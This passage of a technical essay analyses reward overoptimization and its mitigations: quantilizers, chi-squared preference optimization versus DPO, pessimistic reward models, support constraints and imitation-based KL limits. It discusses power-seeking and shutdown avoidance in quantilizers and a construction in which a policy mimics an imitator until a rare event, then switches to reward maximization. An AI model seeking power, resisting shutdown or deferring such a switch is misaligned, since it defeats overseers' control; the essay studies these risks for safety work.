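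*Embedded Agency* also warns that reducing q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. If theft does $1 million of damage, reducing q from 0.6 to 0.2 increases the visible takings from $2,617 to $3,975, but the true result falls from a gain of $950 to a loss of $1,025. If people already do a task at a risk that society accepts, designers can decide how many times that risk they would tolerate without estimating the cost. This method doesn't work for a new kind of task, because there is no accepted risk to use as a baseline.

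### Is a quantilizer just a limited maximizer?

Another objection holds that a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) is equivalent to a maximizer restricted to strategies it can describe in about n bits. If the reference favours short descriptions, every n-bit strategy has a probability of at least roughly 2^(−n), so the quantilizer's top fraction does about as well as the best of them. Conversely, a maximizer could use a pseudorandom generator to list strategies drawn from the reference. If the list is a few times 2^n strategies long, it will almost certainly include one from the top fraction, and the maximizer can specify that strategy's position in about n bits. Since a capable maximizer may be dangerous even with a short output, the objection concludes that quantilizing adds nothing.

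A quantilizer and a maximizer limited to a fixed number of bits are equivalent only in the proxy reward they can achieve. Four bits are enough to specify any of the ten fundraising actions, so a maximizer limited to four bits would steal every time. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 would steal 1.6% of the time. The maximizer's density ratio can be very large because it always takes the same action, whereas the quantilizer spreads its choices over everything in the top fraction.

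The objection is more convincing as a warning about particular references. Dangerous programs may be fairly common in a distribution over random short programs, but under a reference that imitates people, a dangerous program that takes 30 bits to describe may be far less likely than one in a billion.

### Power-seeking and self-preservation

A quantilizer can still tend to seek power if its reference does. Turner and Tadepalli analyze quantilizers whose reference is uniform over outcomes, and consider every way of rearranging a set of rewards among those outcomes. If one group of outcomes contains several copies of another, the quantilizer favours the larger group under most rearrangements. Most reward functions give an agent a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, because it can usually reach more outcomes that way than by accepting shutdown. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking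 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the same proposition.

The result depends on the uniform reference. If an agent can reach ten equally likely outcomes and only one involves shutdown, the reference avoids shutdown 90% of the time. The quantilizer avoids it just as often when averaged over all rearrangements of the rewards. With a reference that resists shutdown only once in a million decisions, a top-1% quantilizer would resist at most once in 10,000, whatever the rewards.

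*Embedded Agency* raises the separate concern that a quantilizer has no particular reason to remain one when it modifies itself or builds new agents. Handing a task to a maximizer is often an effective way to get a high score. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid doing so if it would be bizarre under the reference. More precisely, the cost bound implies that if the reference builds or runs a maximizer with probability d, the quantilizer does so with probability at most d/q. If the reference imitates fundraisers, d may be negligible. But a reference that imitates machine-learning engineers would offer little protection, because they write and run maximizers in their ordinary work.

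## Learning guarantees for chi-squared preference optimization

The guarantee for quantilizers takes the average harm under the reference policy as given. Learning theory concerns how much data a developer needs before an optimized policy is reliably good. In offline preference learning, the developer has a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two outputs sampled from the reference policy, and a judge's choice between them.

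Overoptimization in this setting could occur because the comparisons contain too little information to do better, or because the training method wastes some of the information they contain. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the method and propose a replacement, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which changes one line of the widely used direct preference optimization (DPO).

### How DPO avoids a separate reward model

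DPO and χPO both assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers output y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the true reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If y₁ has a reward 1 higher than y₂, the judge prefers it 73% of the time. Standard RLHF fits a reward model to these comparisons and then optimizes a policy against it.

DPO combines these two steps. Under a KL penalty, the optimal density ratio w(y) is exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms gives

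r(y) = β · log w(y) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant cancels when a judge compares two outputs for the same prompt, so the policy's own density ratios are enough to predict the judge's choice. DPO picks the policy that makes the observed choices most likely, by maximizing the sum over all comparisons of

log σ(β · log w(y₊) − β · log w(y₋))

where y₊ is the output the judge preferred and y₋ is the other one. The result is the KL-optimal policy for a reward model that exists only implicitly, so DPO inherits the KL penalty's weak control over rare outputs.

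### From log w to w + log w

Repeating the substitution with a chi-squared penalty fails because the chi-squared-optimal policy gives zero probability to any output with a low enough reward. Two outputs with rewards of 0 and 0.3 may both get zero probability, and the difference between their rewards then can't be recovered from the policy.

Huang and colleagues therefore use the mixed penalty described earlier, which combines KL with half chi-squared. Its optimality condition is

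r(y) = β · (w(y) + log w(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Every reward now corresponds to a different positive ratio, so the substitution works again. χPO maximizes the sum of

log σ(clip[β · (w(y₊) + log w(y₊)) − β · (w(y₋) + log w(y₋))])

The KL term is needed only to make the substitution valid. Replacing log w with γ · log w, for any 0 < γ ≤ 1, leaves the guarantee unchanged.

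The extra w matters most when ratios are large. Suppose β = 0.05 and the data imply that one output's reward should be 1 higher than that of another output, whose ratio is 1. To fit this difference, DPO must make the better output about 485 million times as likely as it is under the reference, while χPO must make it only about 18 times as likely.

The clip function limits the difference inside the brackets to between −2R and 2R, where rewards range from 0 to R. True reward differences never exceed R, so a larger implied difference must be wrong. Once a pair reaches the limit, moving its two ratios further apart no longer improves the objective. DPO has no such limit, so it can always fit a single comparison slightly better by making the losing output less likely relative to the winner.

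### Why a reward model's accuracy carries over

Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on outputs from the reference policy. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument that limited the average error earlier, the average size of its error under another policy π is at most

√(1 + chi-squared) · ε = √C · ε

where C is the coverage coefficient of π. (Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the lemma that Huang and colleagues prove concerns the difference between an output of π and an output of the reference, but it has the same form.)

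If a reward model is wrong by 1 on a single one-in-a-million output and exactly right on all others, its root-mean-square error is 0.001. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 then has an average reward error of at most 0.01. Under the matching KL limit of 4.61 nats, a policy can produce that output 38% of the time, which makes its average reward error 0.38.

### How the penalty cancels the error

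An optimizer tends to choose policies that the reward model overrates. Under the mixed penalty, a policy with coverage coefficient C can be overrated by at most √C · ε, while the chi-squared part of its penalty is β · (C − 1)/2. The penalty grows in proportion to C and the possible error only with its square root. The error minus the penalty is therefore never more than

ε²/(2β) + β/2

however far the policy moves from the reference. With ε and β both equal to 0.01, the limit is 0.01.

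KL regularization does not give this protection. If a policy produces the mistaken one-in-a-million output 38% of the time, the reward model overrates that policy by 0.38. With β = 0.01, the KL penalty is about 0.046, which is much smaller than the overestimate, so the KL-regularized objective still favors the policy. The half chi-squared penalty at the same β is about 700.

The penalty has a cost, because it also counts against good policies. If a good policy has coverage coefficient C*, the mixed penalty lowers its score by an amount of order β · C*, and the reward model may underrate it by up to √C* · ε. The optimized policy scores at least as well as this good policy after the penalty. Adding up the possible errors, its average true reward is lower by at most roughly

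√C* · ε + β · C* + ε²/β

Increasing β raises the middle term and lowers the last. Setting β to ε/√C* makes all three terms equal to √C* · ε.

This argument requires a policy that maximizes a penalized reward, and χPO never explicitly maximizes one. Huang and colleagues use a second lemma to show that the χPO policy still meets this requirement. They define the implicit reward of any policy as β · (w + log w). The policy meets the optimality condition for that reward by construction, and because the penalty is convex, this is enough to make it optimal. The χPO policy therefore maximizes the reward implied by its own density ratios, minus the mixed penalty.

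### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 3.1 bounds the regret of χPO relative to any other policy π*, meaning how far χPO's average true reward falls short of that policy's. With n comparisons and a finite class of |Π| candidate policies, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every π* at once, up to a constant factor:

regret ≤ V · e^(2R) · √(C* · L/n) + β · C* + V² · e^(4R) · L/(β · n)

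Here L is log(|Π|/δ), V is a bound on the implicit rewards, and C* is the coverage coefficient of π*. With the best β, only the square-root term matters, so the number of comparisons needed for a given regret is proportional to C*.

The number of comparisons χPO needs scales with the coverage coefficient of the policy it has to compete with. This coefficient is 1 for the reference policy, 100 for a top-1% quantilizer, and 1 million for a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million answer. Matching the quantilizer to a given accuracy therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons as matching the reference. For DPO and other methods without a chi-squared penalty, the number scales with the coefficient of the worst-covered policy in the whole class, which may be extremely large for a language model.

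The theorem assumes that the class of candidate policies contains the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty, a condition called realizability. It also assumes that, for every candidate policy, the implicit rewards of any two outputs for the same prompt differ by at most V. Huang and colleagues note that developers can measure V and control it by clipping. The theorem applies to the policy that maximizes the χPO objective, which training a neural network may not find.

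The best β depends on the coverage coefficient C*, which the developer does not know. Setting β proportional to 1/√n doesn't require knowing C*, but the regret then scales with C* instead of √C*, so the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of C*. In one natural setting, some value of β gives the √C* rate against all policies at once, but the paper gives no method for finding it from data.

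The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If one output's reward is 10 higher than another's, it loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a modest data set cannot distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 15. The required number of comparisons includes the square of this factor, e^(4R), which is 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. Earlier guarantees for this model have the same exponential dependence on R.

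### A limit on average regret, not on catastrophes

The theorem does not limit the probability of any particular catastrophe. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and χPO's regret is 0.01 relative to a policy whose outputs all have a reward of 0.8. The policy χPO learns could still produce an output with a reward of 0 one time in 80, if its other outputs all have a reward of 0.8.

Giving catastrophes a much lower reward does not solve this, because it increases R. If the worst output's reward is 100 units below the best output's, e^(4R) is about 10^174 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

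The optimal policy's density ratio is at most about 1 + R/β, which limits rare outputs, but tuning β for low regret loosens this bound as the data grow. With β = 1/√n and R = 1, the bound rises from 101 at 10,000 comparisons to 1,001 at 1 million. A harmful output with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy could then reach about one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. More data justify more optimization on average, even if none of the data concern the harmful output. A developer who cares most about rare harms should therefore choose β based on the density ratio they can tolerate, and accept some regret.

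### The four-answer example with 10,000 comparisons

The earlier example with a decent answer and two rare ones also illustrates the theorem. With n = 10,000, each rare answer has a reference probability of 1 in 20,000. About 13.5% of the time, no comparison includes either rare answer, so the learner must break a tie between the true rewards and a version with the rare answers' rewards swapped. The table shows the policies that result from the wrong choice when β = 0.01.

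| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 99.76% |
| Rare and excellent | 0.005% | 1 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Rare and worthless | 0.005% | 0 | 1 | almost 100% | 0.24% |
| Common and worthless | 49.99% | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The decent answer has a ratio w of about 2, so its w + log w is 2.69. The worthless rare answer has a learned reward 0.5 higher, which is 50β, so its w + log w is 52.69 and its ratio is 48.8. Multiplying this ratio by the answer's reference probability of 0.00005 gives the χPO figure of 0.24%.

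DPO produces the worthless rare answer in all but about two of every 10^18 tries. Its average true reward is almost zero, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.499 for χPO.

DPO also lowers the probability of every answer in the data, including the decent answer that judges preferred, and moves that probability to an answer no judge saw. Huang and colleagues point out that this reproduces a pattern researchers had seen in practice, where DPO often makes both preferred and rejected outputs less likely. They also examine a popular remedy, which adds a term rewarding the policy for giving high probability to the reference policy's outputs. The remedy does not help in this example because the right and wrong policies give those outputs the same average log-probability.

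A larger β would fix DPO's problem here. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate example in which no β works well. It adds a second prompt, on which a common answer is only slightly better than the rest. With a large β, DPO barely favors that common answer, while with a small β it favors the worthless rare answer to the original prompt. If the common answer is better by 0.054 and the two prompts are equally frequent, DPO's regret is at least 0.015 for any β, relative to always giving the good common answer. χPO's regret is 0.0014 with β = 0.01. DPO's regret here shrinks only like 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it requires squaring n, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

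The construction assumes that the learner breaks ties in the worst way, so it establishes a possible failure and not a typical one. (In a small summarization experiment by Huang and colleagues, χPO's average win rate was higher than DPO's at every setting they tried.)

### Preferences that no reward can describe

Judges may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible if they choose by assigning each output a reward. A common goal in this case is the minimax winner, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that data with good coverage of the minimax winner is no longer enough to learn it.

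An example with three answers shows that comparison data can include a minimax winner without being enough to identify it. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and never produces C, and judges are evenly split between A and B. In one case, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so always answering A is a minimax winner. In a second case, A and B swap roles. The comparisons contain only A and B, so no number of them can distinguish the two cases. Any policy, including a mixture, loses to some rival at least 58% of the time in one of the two cases.

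The theorem shows the same thing for a pair of problems in which the minimax winner's density ratio is at most 2. For any learning method and any amount of data, the learned policy loses to some rival about 53% of the time or more, on average, in at least one of the two problems. A learner needs information about a policy's possible rivals to know that the policy is unbeatable, and the data may not cover all of them.

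An iterative version of χPO, in which the policy plays against itself, succeeds if every policy has a nearly optimal opponent that the reference covers well. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that the error can shrink like 1/n in two-player games with a KL penalty. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the proof requires data that cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent.

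### Whether KL is too weak

Later theoretical results are more favorable to KL. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that keeps the KL penalty but makes the reward model pessimistic. The method fits a reward model to the data, then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each output's score, with a larger allowance where the data are less informative. It then applies the usual KL formula to the lowered scores.

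Zhao and colleagues measure success by the regularized objective, which is the average true reward minus the penalty. To come within τ of the objective's maximum, the method needs a number of samples proportional to C/(βτ), where C measures how well the data cover the KL-optimal policy for the true reward. A previous analysis without pessimism required data that cover every policy well. They also prove that no method can avoid the dependence on the KL-optimal policy's coverage, although their upper and lower bounds measure coverage in slightly different ways.

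Pessimism also fixes the four-answer example. The simplest version, for a finite list of answers, assigns the lowest possible reward, 0, to any answer that never appears in the data. The KL-optimal policy then gives the decent answer almost every time, even at β = 0.01. KL regularization is therefore too weak when the reward model is uncorrected, as in standard RLHF and DPO, but not when it is combined with a reliable estimate of uncertainty.

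Huang and colleagues write that nobody can compute such allowances faithfully for large language models, while Zhao and colleagues point to heuristics that approximate them. If an allowance fails to lower a rare output's score, KL still amplifies that output exponentially. The chi-squared penalty needs only the density ratio, which developers can compute exactly.

#### Why chi-squared seems to need no coverage

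Zhao and colleagues obtain an even better result for penalties whose function f is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some fixed positive number. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/(βτ), with no coverage term and no pessimism. Half chi-squared meets this condition, but KL doesn't because the curvature of w log w is 1/w, which approaches zero as w grows.

The experiments on recognizing handwritten digits compared a uniform reference policy with one that answered "0" more than half the time. The difference in coverage produced a clear performance gap at small sample sizes under KL, but the gap soon disappeared under chi-squared.

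This result uses a different objective from Theorem 3.1, where the number of comparisons grows with C*/τ², so it may not be the large improvement it seems. A regularized objective is curved near its maximum, so a small error in the policy lowers it by only about the square of that error, whereas average reward alone has no such curvature and falls in proportion to the error. Zhao and colleagues explain in a poster that the error in reward estimates shrinks only like 1/√n, so learning to maximize plain reward takes on the order of 1/τ² samples.

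The coverage term disappears because the regularized objective already counts distance from the reference as a loss. Its best policy under chi-squared stays close to the reference, and the data cover it automatically. Coverage returns when one asks about true reward. The proof by Zhao and colleagues implies that, under half chi-squared, the loss in the regularized objective is at most ε²/β. The loss in true reward relative to a policy with coverage coefficient C* is therefore at most

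ε²/β + β · (C* − 1)/2

Choosing β = ε/√C* makes this at most 1.5 · √C* · ε, which has the same form as the bound for χPO. The better rate thus applies to a goal that becomes easier when β is large, and data about good but unusual outputs are still needed.

The same caution applies to the KL result. In the four-answer example, the KL-optimal policy for the true reward at β = 0.01 almost always gives the excellent rare answer, and its coverage coefficient is about 20,000. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound for pessimistic KL guarantees nothing, even though the method would settle on the decent answer. Theorem 3.1 covers this case because it allows comparison with any policy, including one that always gives the decent answer.

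#### Fast learning does not imply control of rare outputs

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a 1/τ rate for KL in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), again using pessimism and assuming coverage of only the optimal policy. This divergence barely restrains rare outputs, as the earlier example with one mistaken reward showed. The protection here comes from the pessimistic reward model, so a fast rate is poor evidence that a divergence would be safe with an ordinary reward model.

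Both directions of KL lose the fast rate when the penalty becomes very weak. The lower bound for the usual direction scales with coverage times the smaller of 1/(βτ) and 1/τ². With τ = 0.01, the smaller term is 1,000 for β = 0.1 and 10,000 for β = 0.001.

Pessimism may matter more in tasks with many steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies a learner that estimates the value of each action over an episode of H steps. If each step's reward is at most 1, the paper's bound on the number of episodes needed without pessimism contains the factor e^(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10^13 for β = 1 and H = 5. Adding pessimism removes this factor and leaves one that grows like H⁷. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that plain KL needs so many episodes.

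### Inference-time pessimism

A developer can also apply the chi-squared penalty without training, by changing how a system chooses among sampled outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that if a reward model has root-mean-square error ε on the reference's outputs for a given prompt, no selection method using it can guarantee regret below ¼ · √C* · ε on every problem. Here C* is again the coverage coefficient of the policy the method is compared with.

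Best-of-N sampling cannot reach this limit in general. N must be large enough for the sample to contain a good output, but the method's coverage coefficient can be as high as N, so its error can grow like √N · ε. Huang, Block and colleagues construct problems where regret grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best N, the guaranteed regret is of order (C* · ε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. For C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.17 with the logarithm included and constants omitted, compared with 0.03 for the best possible method.

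Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the policy that is optimal under half chi-squared. It works in two steps:

- Draw N outputs from the reference, score them, and find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) equals 1.
- Go through sampled outputs one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β), and return the first one accepted.

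Suppose β = 0.2 and four sampled outputs score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The threshold is 0.4, and the weights are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Best-of-4 always returns the output that scored 0.9, while the pessimistic method is only 2.5 times as likely to accept it as to accept the output that scored 0.6, so it does less damage if the 0.9 score is a mistake.

With a well-chosen β, this method achieves regret of order √C* · ε, which is optimal up to a constant. Increasing the number of samples N does not weaken the guarantee, because β, not N, controls the amount of optimization. Performance can still fall from an early peak as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

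Rejection sampling takes far fewer draws with chi-squared regularization than with KL, because the number of draws needed is roughly the largest density ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, that is on the order of 20 draws for chi-squared and up to 485 million for KL.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested inference-time pessimism on school mathematics problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With their weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers (best-of-N) lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the pessimistic method with a tuned β raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With their largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. They suspect that the differences are often small because each answer is simply right or wrong. In that case, the ideal policy spreads its probability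 evenly over correct answers, and best-of-N is already close to optimal in theory.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a different form of pessimistic selection, in a simplified model where outputs are normally distributed vectors and the true reward is a linear function of them. It proves that pessimism, set up correctly, strictly improves on best-of-N in this model. Even a perfect selector gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations of true reward, or about 4.2 for N = 8,192. Beyond a few thousand samples, more samples therefore add little, and the reward model's errors matter more than the number of samples.

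## Support constraints and references learned from people

Every guarantee so far compares the optimized policy with the reference policy. But developers usually trust the people the reference was trained to imitate, rather than the reference itself. Whether the guarantees also hold for a comparison with those people depends on how much probability the reference assigns to things they would never do.

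A density-ratio cap or a finite budget of KL or chi-squared divergence rules out any output that has zero probability under the reference model. But a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so a support constraint that forbids only zero-probability outputs has no effect. Developers therefore have to choose a threshold below which an output counts as unsupported.

A probability threshold on whole outputs works badly because all long texts are improbable. An ordinary answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^(−60). A harmful reply of five tokens, each with a probability of 1%, has a probability of 10^(−10). Any threshold that excludes the harmful reply therefore also excludes the ordinary answer. A threshold on each token avoids this problem but allows the harmful reply, since 1% is not especially low for a single token.

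### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

Support constraints come from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and cannot try new ones. Many methods estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action available next. The estimated value of an action that isn't in the log is a guess, and the highest of many guesses tends to be an overestimate. The error then spreads to the estimated value of every action that leads to that choice.

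Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in 2018 to prevent this. BCQ trains a generative model on the log and considers only actions close to those the model produces. A later version for problems with a finite number of actions considers an action only if its estimated probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely action's.

In 2019 Kumar and colleagues introduced BEAR and argued that a learner should stay within the support of the logged behaviour without having to match its probabilities. Suppose the log comes from a policy that picks uniformly at random among ten actions. Always taking the best action gives a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, at each step and 230 nats over 100 steps. A tight KL limit would keep the agent acting mostly at random, while a support constraint would let it take the best action every time.

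This is a good argument when the logged actions are harmless and the main danger is a wrong value estimate for an unfamiliar action. It is much less reassuring when the log contains a rare harmful action, because a support constraint lets the agent take that action every time.

### Behaviour-supported policy optimization

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply a support constraint to language models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They define support by the reward model's training data rather than by the reference policy, because those data determine where the reward model's scores are reliable. Token a is supported after the text s if β(a|s), the probability that a comes next in those data, is above zero.

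Dai and colleagues estimate β by changing the design of the reward model. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Their reward model keeps both layers and trains on next-token prediction as well as human preferences. A single network can then score a response and flag its unsupported tokens, with almost no extra computation.

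The penalty acts on the estimated value of each token, meaning the total reward that the policy can expect after choosing it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of Q at the next step) if β(a|s) > 0, and Q_min otherwise

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and Q_min is the lowest total reward possible. Dai and colleagues prove that applying this rule repeatedly always leads to the same set of values. An unsupported token then never has a higher value than a supported one, so a policy that moves to the highest-valued token at each step stays within the support. (If the two values are equal, the policy has to choose the supported token.)

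The constraint does not change the values of supported tokens for a policy that uses only those tokens. KL regularization, by contrast, penalizes every departure from the reference, including harmless ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that each round of optimization improves the policy until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

"Best" here means best according to the proxy reward, so the theorem's usefulness depends on how accurately the reward model scores outputs within the support. If one supported output has the highest score by mistake, the best supported policy always produces it, however rare it was in the data. In experiments, the reward model was considerably more accurate on supported responses than on unsupported ones, but a reliable guarantee would require that it make no large errors on any supported response.

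The proofs also use a threshold of zero, which would exclude nothing in a real language model. The code instead treats a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is 1 in 10,000 or less, and assigns a value of −15 when the policy chooses such a token. The published algorithm also keeps the KL penalty from the standard RLHF procedure. These choices are sensible, but they mean the theorem describes an idealized version of the method.

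Dai and colleagues point out that a prompt unlike anything in the reward model's data may have no supported response. A model that imitates people has a similar problem in unfamiliar situations, where it has no record of what people would do.

### What imitation training controls

Developers usually train an imitator by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded human actions as probable as possible. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, explains that this is equivalent to minimizing KL(person‖imitator), averaged over the recorded situations.

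KL(person‖imitator) hardly penalizes an imitator for putting extra probability on rare outputs. Suppose a person never does X, and the imitator gives X a probability of 1 in 10,000 but otherwise matches the person. Then KL(person‖imitator) is −log 0.9999, or about 0.0001 nats, while KL(imitator‖person) is infinite.

Even a well-trained imitator may give some probability to an action X that the person never takes. After seeing the person act 10,000 times without doing X, it still can't tell whether the person never does X or does it very rarely. By Laplace's rule of succession, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over how often the person does X should give it a probability of 1 in 10,002. Lowering that to one in a million would take about a million observations of similar situations, all without X.

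Optimization can then amplify this small probability. With budgets matched to a top-1% quantilizer, as before, a density-ratio cap of 100 allows the optimized policy to do X 1% of the time. A chi-squared budget of 99 allows 10%, and a KL budget of 4.61 nats allows 57%. The cap is the strictest of the three, but it still allows the policy to do something the person never does.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for KL (Proposition 1). For any ε above zero, a policy and a person can both be within ε nats of the imitator while KL(policy‖person) is infinite. In their example, with ε at most 1, the person never does X, and the policy is identical to the imitator, which does X with probability ε/2. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's is −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite. Since the policy is still identical to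 the imitator, the problem exists before any optimization.

### A triangle inequality for density ratios

Max-divergence does not have this defect. For any output,

π/π_person = (π/π_imitator) · (π_imitator/π_person)

so the largest ratio on the left is at most the product of the largest ratios on the right. Taking logarithms gives a triangle inequality: the max-divergence of the policy from the person is at most its max-divergence from the imitator plus the imitator's from the person. If the imitator makes no output more than 3 times as likely as the person does, a cap of 100 relative to the imitator guarantees a cap of 300 relative to the person.

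Imitation training controls the average, over the person's own actions, of the logarithm of the person's probability divided by the imitator's. Actions the person never takes contribute nothing to that average, so the training does not control the inverse ratio, the imitator's probability divided by the person's.

A very accurate imitator still gives some protection. If KL(person‖imitator) is ε nats for whole outputs, the imitator assigns a total probability of at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is less than ε, to outputs the person never produces. A density-ratio cap of c then keeps their total probability below cε. This is useful only if ε is far smaller than 1/c, which is hard to achieve for long texts because KL divergence adds up over tokens. For example, an average of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens gives 5 nats, which raises the bound on the imitator's probability to 99%.

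Training the imitator to minimize KL(imitator‖person) would address the problem directly, but this divergence can't be calculated from recordings of people. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that demonstrations are enough to calculate KL(expert‖policy) but not KL(policy‖expert), because the learner has no access to the expert's probabilities.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that, however many demonstrations there are and whatever imitator the learner produces, KL(imitator‖demonstrator) is infinite for some demonstrator. This happens because, on a question missing from the data, the imitator sometimes gives an answer that this demonstrator never gives.

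It is easier to learn a student policy with a small KL(student‖teacher) when the teacher is another language model than when it is a person. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove guarantees for this kind of learning in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*. The learner needs at least the teacher's probability for each action in its data, which a language model can supply and a person can't.

With only those probabilities, the guarantee also assumes a fixed limit on how many times more likely any candidate student can make an episode than the teacher does. The triangle inequality requires the same kind of limit, so the theorem cannot establish that limit. Liu and colleagues add that the factor can grow exponentially with episode length even when the ratio at each step is bounded.

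### Reward-maximizing policies close to a Bayesian imitator

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 for X relied on many observations of similar situations. In a new kind of situation, an imitator has much less reason to rule anything out. Cohen and colleagues show that an optimized policy can exploit this uncertainty, even if the imitator learned from completely trustworthy people.

The idealized imitator uses Solomonoff induction. It gives every program that could be generating the person's actions a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the program. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more actions, and its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

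Theorem 1 applies once a simple event has happened for the first time, such as a clock reaching step one million. From then on, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible proxy reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ · log 2 nats over its remaining lifetime. Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the proxy reward, the event and a number that sets the target level of reward, plus a constant for the code that combines them. The paper states the looser bound Δ/log 2, but its proof gives Δ · log 2.

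The proof constructs this policy and shows that the imitator already gives it some probability:

1. Let π* be the policy that a program finds by searching for one whose expected proxy reward exceeds the target.
2. For every program that the imitator considers, there is a modified program that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts that the person will follow π*. It is at most Δ bits longer than the original.
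3. The modified program therefore has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight. The event has never happened before, so the two have made identical predictions, and the data cannot have changed the ratio of their weights.
4. Added together, the modified programs have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it.

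The bound does not depend on what the person has done so far or how long the imitator has observed them. More data can only make it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, but by Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step 10^12, for example, is such an event, and it takes very few bits to describe.

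An agent can also save its whole KL budget for the event. It copies the imitator until then, which keeps its divergence at zero, and then switches to π*. This works whenever the reward does not depend on acting quickly.

### What the construction implies for other constraints

The last step of the proof bounds the density ratio of π* to the imitator for every sequence of actions, not just the average logarithm of that ratio. The ratio is never more than 2^Δ, so any cap looser than 2^Δ also fails to stop the optimized policy from following π* every time.

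With a stricter budget, the policy can still follow π* some of the time. The imitator behaves as if it followed π* with probability at least 2^(−Δ), so the earlier limits for an event with reference probability q apply with q = 2^(−Δ). Here, each limit is a probability of following π* that the constraint definitely allows. The constraint may allow more, because the imitator might give π* more weight than 2^(−Δ). The table uses the same matched budgets as before.

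| Constraint | Budget | Δ = 20 bits | Δ = 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 4.61 nats | 38% | 0.67% |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 1% | 3 × 10^(−150) |
| Density-ratio cap | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 × 10^(−300) |

At Δ = 20, following π* every time requires a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats and a density ratio of at most about one million. A 20-nat budget, the larger of the two that Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, would allow this. A density-ratio cap of 100 would exclude it if the true ratio is near the bound, though the proof does not show that it is.

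Twenty bits is probably far too low for Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe its constant as small, covering the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements, but even short code normally takes hundreds or thousands of bits. At Δ = 1,000, following π* every time could take up to 693 nats. A 20-nat budget would then guarantee room to follow π* only about 3% of the time, which is still high for a policy that might be catastrophic. Under the density-ratio cap, the corresponding probability is negligible. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against KL budgets than against density-ratio caps.

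However, the cap has to apply to the whole episode, because a cap of 100 on each step would allow a ratio of 100 million after four steps. A support threshold on each token has a similar weakness. If a one-in-a-million change of behaviour is spread evenly over four tokens, each token has a probability of about 3%.

It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to real language models. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and its prior favours short programs but contains no knowledge of people. A model that knows a lot about human behaviour might assign a probability far below 2^(−Δ) to someone becoming a reward-maximizer at step one million. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a warning about increasingly careful predictors. Their experiment with the language model Mixtral supports part of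 the argument.

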